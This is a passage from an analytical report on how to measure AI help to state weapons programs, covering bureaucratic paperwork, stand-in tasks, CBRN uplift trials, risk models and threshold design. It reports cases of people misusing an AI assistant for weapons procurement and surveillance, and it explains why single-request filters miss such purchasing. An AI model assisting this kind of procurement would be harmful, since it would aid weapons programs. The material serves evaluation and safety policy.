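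The programs had to meet up to 49 information requirements, and each took about a year on average, half for writing and half for review. The reviews could involve as many as 56 organizations at eight levels. GAO's count of staff days covers only the writing, so the total labor was higher.

If AI halved the time spent writing, each program would save 2,800 staff days, or about 12 person-years. But a requirement that used to take a year would still take nine months, only 25% less, because the six months of review would not change.

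A secret program in another country might have much less paperwork for AI to speed up. GAO found that some classified US programs and five commercial firms used fewer documents and reviews. The officials it surveyed rated only about half of the ordinary requirements as highly valuable. A very bureaucratic program could save a lot of labor with AI, but it might save as much by dropping unneeded documents. GAO's figures are more than a decade old, and its sample does not represent all US programs.

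### Lawful stand-ins for office work

Evaluators could test AI help with this work without weapons-related material, because most large organizations write similar documents. Three ordinary tasks would cover much of this work.

| Task | What participants receive | Who accepts the result | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender for school furniture | A list of 40 items, a budget and suppliers' offers | A procurement officer | Choosing an offer that does not meet the specification |
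| Customs form for coffee machines | An invoice and a packing list | A customs specialist | Declaring the wrong value |
| Report on a water pump test | Measurements and a reporting standard | An engineer | Leaving out a failed test |

Researchers could randomly assign experienced clerks and engineers to work with or without the model being tested. Both groups should have the tools they would normally use, such as templates, translation software and older AI models. Simulated suppliers could reply after fixed delays, so that differences in reply times don't make one group look faster. No task would require participants to hide anything or get around a rule, so the test would measure only the clerical work that lawful and unlawful purchasing have in common.

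The main measure would be the hours each person spends before a reviewer accepts the document, including the time for checking and correction that the net-saving formula counts. Suppose a clerk without AI needs 15 minutes to price each of the 40 items and 6 hours to write the tender, or 16 hours in all. With AI, the clerk spends an hour giving instructions, 3 minutes checking each item and 2 hours editing, or 5 hours in all. The saving is 11 hours if the reviewer accepts both tenders the first time.

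Evaluators should measure error rates for whole documents as well as single entries. If a model gets each item right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 45% of its 40-item tenders will be free of errors (0.98⁴⁰). At 99.5% accuracy, the share rises to 82%. Evaluators should also record how much delay each mistake causes, since a spelling mistake takes seconds to fix but a wrong number on a customs form could hold up a delivery for weeks. Evaluators could plant a few faulty offers among the good ones to see whether people using AI still notice them.

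Measuring only writing time can miss the benefit of a better draft that needs fewer rounds of review. Suppose a report takes 10 working days to write and goes through three rounds of review, each lasting 15 days including revisions, for a total of 55 days. If AI cuts the writing to 2 days, the total falls to 47. If AI doesn't speed up the writing but improves the draft enough to avoid one round, the total falls to 40. Only rounds with the real reviewers should count. Time a user spends on criticism from a model, as in the Chinese proposal, counts as writing time.

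To measure how many staff AI replaces, evaluators could give three people with AI the same monthly workload as five people without it, then compare how often each group meets its deadlines and has its work accepted. This is better than dividing the hours saved by the hours in a working week, because some jobs require a particular person. A manager may still have to sign every contract. But a clerk with AI might replace a translator even if the total hours hardly change.

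There is some evidence of smaller teams in another kind of state office work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. It is hard to say how much of the work AI replaced without knowing how accurate the investigations are or how many people the unit would have cut anyway.

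Grant applications would need a slightly different test because they mix writing with science. Researchers could give some participants a finished study design to write up and others only a general topic. If AI saves time only for the first group, it is mostly helping with clerical work. If the second group also produces designs that independent scientists accept, the AI is contributing some of the expertise.

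### Paperwork and restricted parts

The main argument against giving these scores much weight is that faster paperwork does not get a buyer a restricted part. A supplier who is not allowed to sell will refuse even a well-written request. Iraq had money and a large purchasing organization, but its biological program could not buy the large equipment it wanted.

Even when a supplier agrees, paperwork may be a small part of the wait. In the invented 42-month program, procurement took ten months and was on the critical path. If paperwork took one of those months and manufacturing and delivery took the other nine, halving the time spent on paperwork would shorten the program by only two weeks.

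The argument is weaker when the goods are available but hard to find or expensive. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that for a third of sanctioned products, and two thirds of the strategic ones, countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced Russia's lost imports. For such goods, saving time on finding offers, comparing them and completing the documents could matter more, but it would not help with the products that nobody replaced.

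AI could also make it easier to send many more requests. If each request has an independent 1% chance of success, 20 requests give an 18% chance of at least one success and 100 give a 63% chance. Suppliers often refuse for the same reason, so the actual gain would be smaller. More requests also increase the risk that someone becomes suspicious. If each supplier has an independent 1% chance of reporting the buyer, requests to 100 suppliers give a 63% chance of at least one report. An evaluator who counted only the requests sent would record a hundredfold increase in output but miss the shared reasons for refusal and the added risk of being reported.

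Faster paperwork can help a program even if it doesn't help the program get restricted parts. Most of what a large program buys is ordinary, and its engineers have to write reports whether or not a delivery arrives. If AI takes over some of this work, specialists can spend the time they save on the bottleneck. An evaluation that tracked only the delivery date of a restricted part would miss this benefit.

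### When every request looks ordinary

Anthropic says purchasing for weapons is especially hard to detect because requests for quotes, tenders and supplier searches are part of normal business. Each of the Russian buyer's requests seemed "individually mundane". Governments have had the same difficulty with the goods. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014) covers 30 cases in which countries reported stopping or investigating suspicious sales to Iran. All the items had civilian uses, and only three were on the relevant control lists. Governments had acted on intelligence about the intended use.

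A filter that examines one request at a time would therefore produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million purchasing requests come from weapons programs. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 weapons-related requests and about 100,000 ordinary ones. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, and the filter would inconvenience many legitimate businesses.

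Reviewing a user's work as a whole is more informative than reviewing single requests. The Russian buyer's briefings to the director openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, which no single price request would have shown. UN inspectors in Iraq likewise combined records from suppliers, banks and government offices. According to UNMOVIC, a supplier's sales data helped them press Iraq in 1995 to disclose parts of its offensive biological program. But even a full record does not always show what someone intends. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein of Anthropic called judging the biology cases "an incredibly nuanced situation".

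A company cannot learn how much clerical help weapons programs receive by counting suspicious requests, because it would miss most of the requests that look ordinary. It is easier to test how much AI helps with paperwork than to detect weapons programs using it. If a weapons program's tender looks much like a school's, the hours AI saves on the school's tender should be a reasonable guide to the hours it would save on the weapons program's. Harmless stand-ins for laboratory work or weapons engineering are rarely so close to the real task.

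## Turning step scores into a threshold

To turn step scores into a decision, an evaluator has to choose a baseline, weight the steps, combine the results, state the uncertainty and fix in advance the figure that will trigger a response. Company thresholds have often lacked such a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy at the time only 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. Only the threshold for AI research was precise, and Anthropic did not explain in the policy how it would measure that threshold.

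### From six scores to one figure

The invented program has six steps, 48 person-months of work and a calendar length of 42 months, and AI halves the time for analysis, simulation and documentation. The baseline is the same staff with the tools they already have. If the evaluator weights each step by its share of the labor, the saving for the whole program is

Saving = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

Here w is a step's share of the labor, and r is the fraction of the step's time that AI saves after checking and correction.

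| Step | Share of labor | Time saved on the step | Saving for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 12.5% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Simulation | 8.3% | 50% | 4.17% |
| Procurement | 20.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical work | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Testing | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Documentation | 4.2% | 50% | 2.08% |
| Whole program | 100% | – | 12.5% |

With equal weights, the estimated time saving would be 25%, because AI halves the time for half of the steps. That is twice the real saving, because the three steps AI helps with are shorter on average than the others.

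Uncertainty in the step scores carries over to the total. Suppose trials show a 50% time saving on the three steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 65%. Those steps make up a quarter of the labor, so the best estimate of the saving for the whole program is 12.5%, with an interval from 7.5% to about 16%. The program crosses a 10% threshold if the evaluator uses the best estimate, but not if the whole interval has to lie above the threshold.

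*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, suggests that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. That makes sense if crossing the threshold only leads to more testing. Restricting a model that millions of people use is more disruptive and requires stronger evidence that the saving is real.

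Setting the threshold beforehand stops an evaluator from moving it after seeing the result, but the measurement must also be precise enough to show whether a score is above or below it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes biology trials at Anthropic in which the ratio of scores with AI to scores without it rose from 1.82 for the model Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just under a preregistered signal of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was below 2.

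### Four rules for the same program

An evaluator could apply at least four different rules to the invented program.

| Rule | What the evaluator has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | AI completes all six steps | Not met, since AI does not help with three of them |
| Replacement of a scarce role | People without a rare specialty do the specialist's work to the same standard | Unknown |
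| Calendar time saved | The program finishes at least 10% sooner | Not crossed, at 7.1% |
| Labor saved | The program needs at least 10% fewer person-hours | Crossed, at 12.5% |

The second result is unknown because hours do not show who could have done the work. The program meets the rule if AI lets an ordinary engineer do simulation that otherwise needs a rare specialist, but not if it only lets the specialist work twice as fast.

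The labor and calendar rules disagree because analysis is the only step on the critical path that AI speeds up. AI would have to cut the analysis by 70%, from 6 months to 1.8, to bring the finish forward by 10%. The calendar result also depends on what the people freed by AI do next. If they can help with the physical work, the program finishes 14.3% to 21.4% sooner, depending on how productive they are. An evaluator could therefore reach either verdict from the same step scores, so the staffing assumption has to be stated along with the result.

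The 10% figure is arbitrary too. At 5% the program would cross both the labor and calendar lines, and at 15% it would cross neither.

Full substitution is the easiest rule to explain, but a model meets it last, long after the model has become useful. The scarce-role rule can detect that a team has gained an ability it lacked, but it misses faster work by a team that already has the specialists it needs. Calendar time is probably closest to what other governments care about, because it determines how long they have to notice a program and respond. It is also the hardest to measure, since the evaluator needs to know how long each step takes and which steps depend on others. Labor is much easier to measure, but a program can save a lot of labor on steps that were not delaying it.

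These rules can be combined. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes setting several thresholds so that each level of risk has its own predefined response. For instance, a 10% saving in labor might trigger a study of the critical path, while a 10% saving in calendar time or the replacement of a scarce specialist might trigger stronger safeguards.

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on speed, which a model would cross by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. They derived this figure from the published thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a minimum that all three could accept. Thresholds based on speed can still differ widely. METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic is far below five but close to the doubling in Anthropic's own policy.

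### A fixed rule tested on 527 novices

In July 2026, a team mostly from Amazon published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues). The paper sets out rules called Threshold Exceedance Criteria and reports a large trial of them, which tested a model before its release and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 527 participants had little or no education in the relevant field and wrote plans for hypothetical attacks.

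Participants worked under one of three conditions:

- The crossover group planned with a search engine on one day, then revised its plans with the model on another.
- The control group had only the search engine and did not return for a second day.
- The treatment group had the model from the start and did not return either.

Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of uplift separately. Generative uplift is the gain from writing a plan with the model, measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. Revisionist uplift is the gain from improving an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's two versions.

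Specialists who did not know which plans involved the model rated each step for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They were told to assume that every earlier step had succeeded, so each score applies to a step that starts from correct inputs.

Under the main rule, the model provides "material uplift" if at least one measure passes two tests for both kinds of uplift. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range (one point on an 11-point scale). A gain on one step can be enough, so component-level assistance can count as material uplift.

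Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model gave expert-level instruction, whether it gave practical technical instruction, and whether the plans were reliable enough. For reliability, they compared the specialists' estimates of success with how often past attempts had succeeded. They count a domain as over the threshold only if it meets every criterion.

| Domain | Material uplift | Sampled output rated expert-level | Reliability tests passed |
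|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 1 of 2 |
| Biological | No | 19% | 0 of 2 |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 2 of 2 |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 0 of 1 |

All four domains passed the remaining test, which covered practical instruction. The chemical result shows the difference between answer quality and uplift, because specialists rated most of the sampled output expert-level, but the model did not improve the plans enough to meet the main rule. After the radiological result, the developers changed the model's training and content filters, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

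The trial is unusually large, and its rule is specific enough for others to apply. But the revisionist comparison has a serious weakness, because some of the measured gain could come from extra time. The crossover group had up to four more hours to work on its plans, and nobody spent a second day revising with only a search engine. Requiring generative uplift as well reduces this problem, and bringing back the control group for a second day would solve it.

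The size test can also miss large relative changes. If specialists raised their estimate of a plan's chance of success from 2% to 11%, the estimate would be more than five times as high. That increase would fail the test because it is less than 10 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% would pass.

The reliability test has no control group, and its threshold varies greatly between domains. For one of the two measures, the threshold was 55% for chemical plans and 7% for radiological ones. The 7% figure is based on only three successes in 42 past attempts. The radiological plans passed with an average of 23%, which would have failed the chemical test. Plans that people wrote without AI might also have passed the radiological test.

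### What would change for experts

Gupta and colleagues left out people with more expertise because they thought that including them would mix up existing ability with help from AI, and that experts were not the people a model would newly enable. The first reason is weak, because a control group of experts would have the same existing ability, and the comparison would subtract it. The second is reasonable for thresholds about novices, but for a state program the question is how much AI helps people who can already do the work.

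A version of the rule for experts would need a different measure. If an expert's plan scores 9.5 out of 10 without AI, even a perfect plan would gain only half a point, so the size test could never detect any uplift. The evaluator could instead require the same quality in both groups and set the size test at a 10% reduction in time. The baseline would also have to include professional software, internal records and colleagues, since a search engine is a poor substitute for an expert's normal tools.

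The crossover design suits a small pool of experts, as long as they do paired tasks in random order. Otherwise practice and extra time would look like help from AI. The evaluator could still require gains to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

Experts would also make the practical-instruction test less useful, because an expert may save a week with a model that only sorts data or fixes a program and teaches them nothing.

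### Models that map benchmark scores to steps

Running a trial for every new model is expensive, so some researchers try to estimate risk from benchmark scores instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. The method multiplies the number of people who would attempt an attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the harm from a successful attack.

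For each step, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate the chance that an attacker with this model would succeed at the step. Repeating this for about five difficulty levels gives a curve from benchmark score to chance of success. The experts also give a range for each estimate, and a computer simulation carries these ranges through to the total.

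SaferAI has mainly applied the method to cyberattacks, which leave far more data than weapons programs do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack. Of the 43 specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. These specialists covered only one kind of attack, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight kinds, an AI model simulated five experts.

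The human estimates varied a lot, especially for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One specialist apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the one without it. The simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average for chances of success, but up to 70% lower for quantities. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, which makes little sense. The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

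There is a good argument for publishing such numbers anyway, because people who disagree can then see which step they disagree about. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities they gave a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests experts can catch some bad figures in a field they know well.

Their forecasts about AI uplift are harder to trust. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but the trial found no such gain. Small errors also grow when a model multiplies the steps. If AI makes success at each of six steps 1.1 times as likely, the chance of completing all six rises by a factor of about 1.8. At 1.2 times, it rises by a factor of about 3. An expert could hardly distinguish 1.1 from 1.2 by judgment, but only 1.2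 would put the total above a twofold threshold.

Many risk models also treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI abilities tend to improve together, but the number of relationships to model grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten. They attribute the heavy use of expert judgment partly to weak evaluations. Better trials of single steps would therefore improve these models more than further rounds of expert estimates would.

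For biology, Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible threshold. They found no test that covers the whole process, has room for higher scores, and is widely accepted by researchers. They sketch a possible future rule in which experts would estimate the uplift for each stage and a simulation would combine the estimates. The rule would apply if the uplift ratio exceeded a preregistered value, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The gain would also have to be concentrated at the bottleneck stages, so that high scores on questions about background knowledge could not trigger the rule alone.

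These models fit a skilled program less well, because they mostly estimate the chance of success. To save effort, Murray and colleagues did not ask experts about steps with a baseline chance of success of at least 85%. In a competent state program, nearly every step could be that likely to succeed. AI might save years of work on those steps without changing the estimated chance of success.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) summarizes another approach, which is to identify the critical steps and measure how much AI reduces their cost. According to Murray and colleagues, a step counts as a bottleneck in this approach if it takes at least 10% of the total resources. They prefer probabilities because costs mix time, money and knowledge, but accept that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift.

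Cost is the better choice for component-level assistance, although the 10% cutoff can leave some of it out. In the invented program, simulation and documentation each take less than 10% of the labor, so only the saving on analysis would count. The total saving would fall from 12.5% to 6.25%, below the 10% line.

### When every useful tool saves labor

The strongest objection to counting labor savings is that spreadsheets and search engines save labor too. A weapons program without either would need far more staff, but nobody proposes to restrict them. If the threshold were a 10% saving, it would cover almost any useful tool.

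Something similar has already happened with a loosely worded threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" gave significant help under a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons. The company said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording.

The usual reply is that only a model's improvement over tools people already have should count. Suppose an analysis takes 100 hours by hand, 40 hours with a spreadsheet and a search engine, and 34 hours with a new AI model. The model saves 66% of the time compared with working by hand but only 15% compared with the existing tools. If a free model can already do the analysis in 35 hours, the new one saves about 3%. Spreadsheets no longer cause a problem under this rule because they are part of the baseline.

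This reply works for old tools, but a baseline that moves with each new model hides steady progress. If ten models in a row each cut the remaining work by 8%, none crosses a 10% threshold, even though together they cut the work by 57%. Anthropic avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2023, and OpenAI does so by using the tools available in 2021. But with a fixed baseline, almost every new model will eventually cross the threshold, including models that anyone can download.

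Evaluators could report both margins, because the saving since a fixed date measures how much easier the work has become, while the saving over the best available alternative measures how much restricting this particular model could achieve. Gupta and colleagues' trial measured something close to the first, because the comparison group had a search engine and no AI model. Measuring the second would require another group with a freely available model.

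The fixed baseline will also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on work without AI to become scarce as people build AI into ordinary work, and researchers may have to run trials to get any. METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

A model can save far more labor than existing tools without being especially dangerous. One that saves a weapons program 15% of its engineering labor might save a carmaker about as much. The objection is therefore a good argument against restricting a model solely because of the labor it saves, but a much weaker one against measuring that labor or using the result to decide which models need closer study. A stricter rule could count only hours saved on the critical path or in the work of scarce specialists. Spreadsheets might still save some of those hours, but the baseline would already account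 for that.

### Weights that have to stay secret

An evaluator needs realistic weights for the steps, but the people who know those weights work in classified programs. A government would be unwise to publish a list of how much labor each step takes and which steps delay the others, because it could help another country plan its own program. Most company evaluators could not see such a list.

One solution is to divide the work. Public evaluators could measure how much time a model saves on harmless versions of each kind of step. Government evaluators with security clearances could then apply the secret weights and release only whether the total saving exceeds the threshold. In the invented program, where AI halves the time on three steps, the total saving exceeds 10% if those steps make up more than 20% of the labor, so the cleared evaluators would only need to say whether they do.

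Publishing exact results would reveal too much about how labor is divided among the steps. If a model halves only the analysis labor and the government reports a total saving of 6.25%, anyone can divide by 50% and learn that analysis takes 12.5% of the labor. Exact totals for six models with sufficiently different step scores would reveal all six weights. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals far less, though many verdicts on slightly different models could still narrow down the weights. Evaluators could limit how many verdicts they publish or report results in broad bands.

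Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues supported a similar arrangement, with different levels of detail for people with different clearances and legal responsibilities. They suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. They also warned that an organization that provides services to an AI developer should not later audit that developer.

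Parts of such a system already exist. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the federal AI testing center to help agencies judge the risk from models. NNSA's cleared staff test models for nuclear and radiological risks. The system still lacks a published procedure for turning such scores into a verdict.

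Officials can easily keep more secret than they need to. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept important AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The same concern applies to a government verdict on a model. Officials could keep the weights secret and still publish the baseline, the formula, the 10% line and how they handle uncertainty.

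Officials could deposit the weights with a second cleared body before seeing a result, so that they couldn't adjust the weights afterward. The second body would repeat the calculation. Outsiders could check the published formula by applying it to a fictional weapons program.

Cleared evaluators would still have to guess some of the weights, because they know their own country's program best and the threshold mainly concerns other countries' programs, which may have fewer specialists, older equipment or less paperwork. The evaluators could run the calculation with several sets of weights based on intelligence about different kinds of program. If a model exceeds the threshold under nearly all of them, errors in the weights matter little. If the result changes between sets, the evaluators should report it as uncertain.
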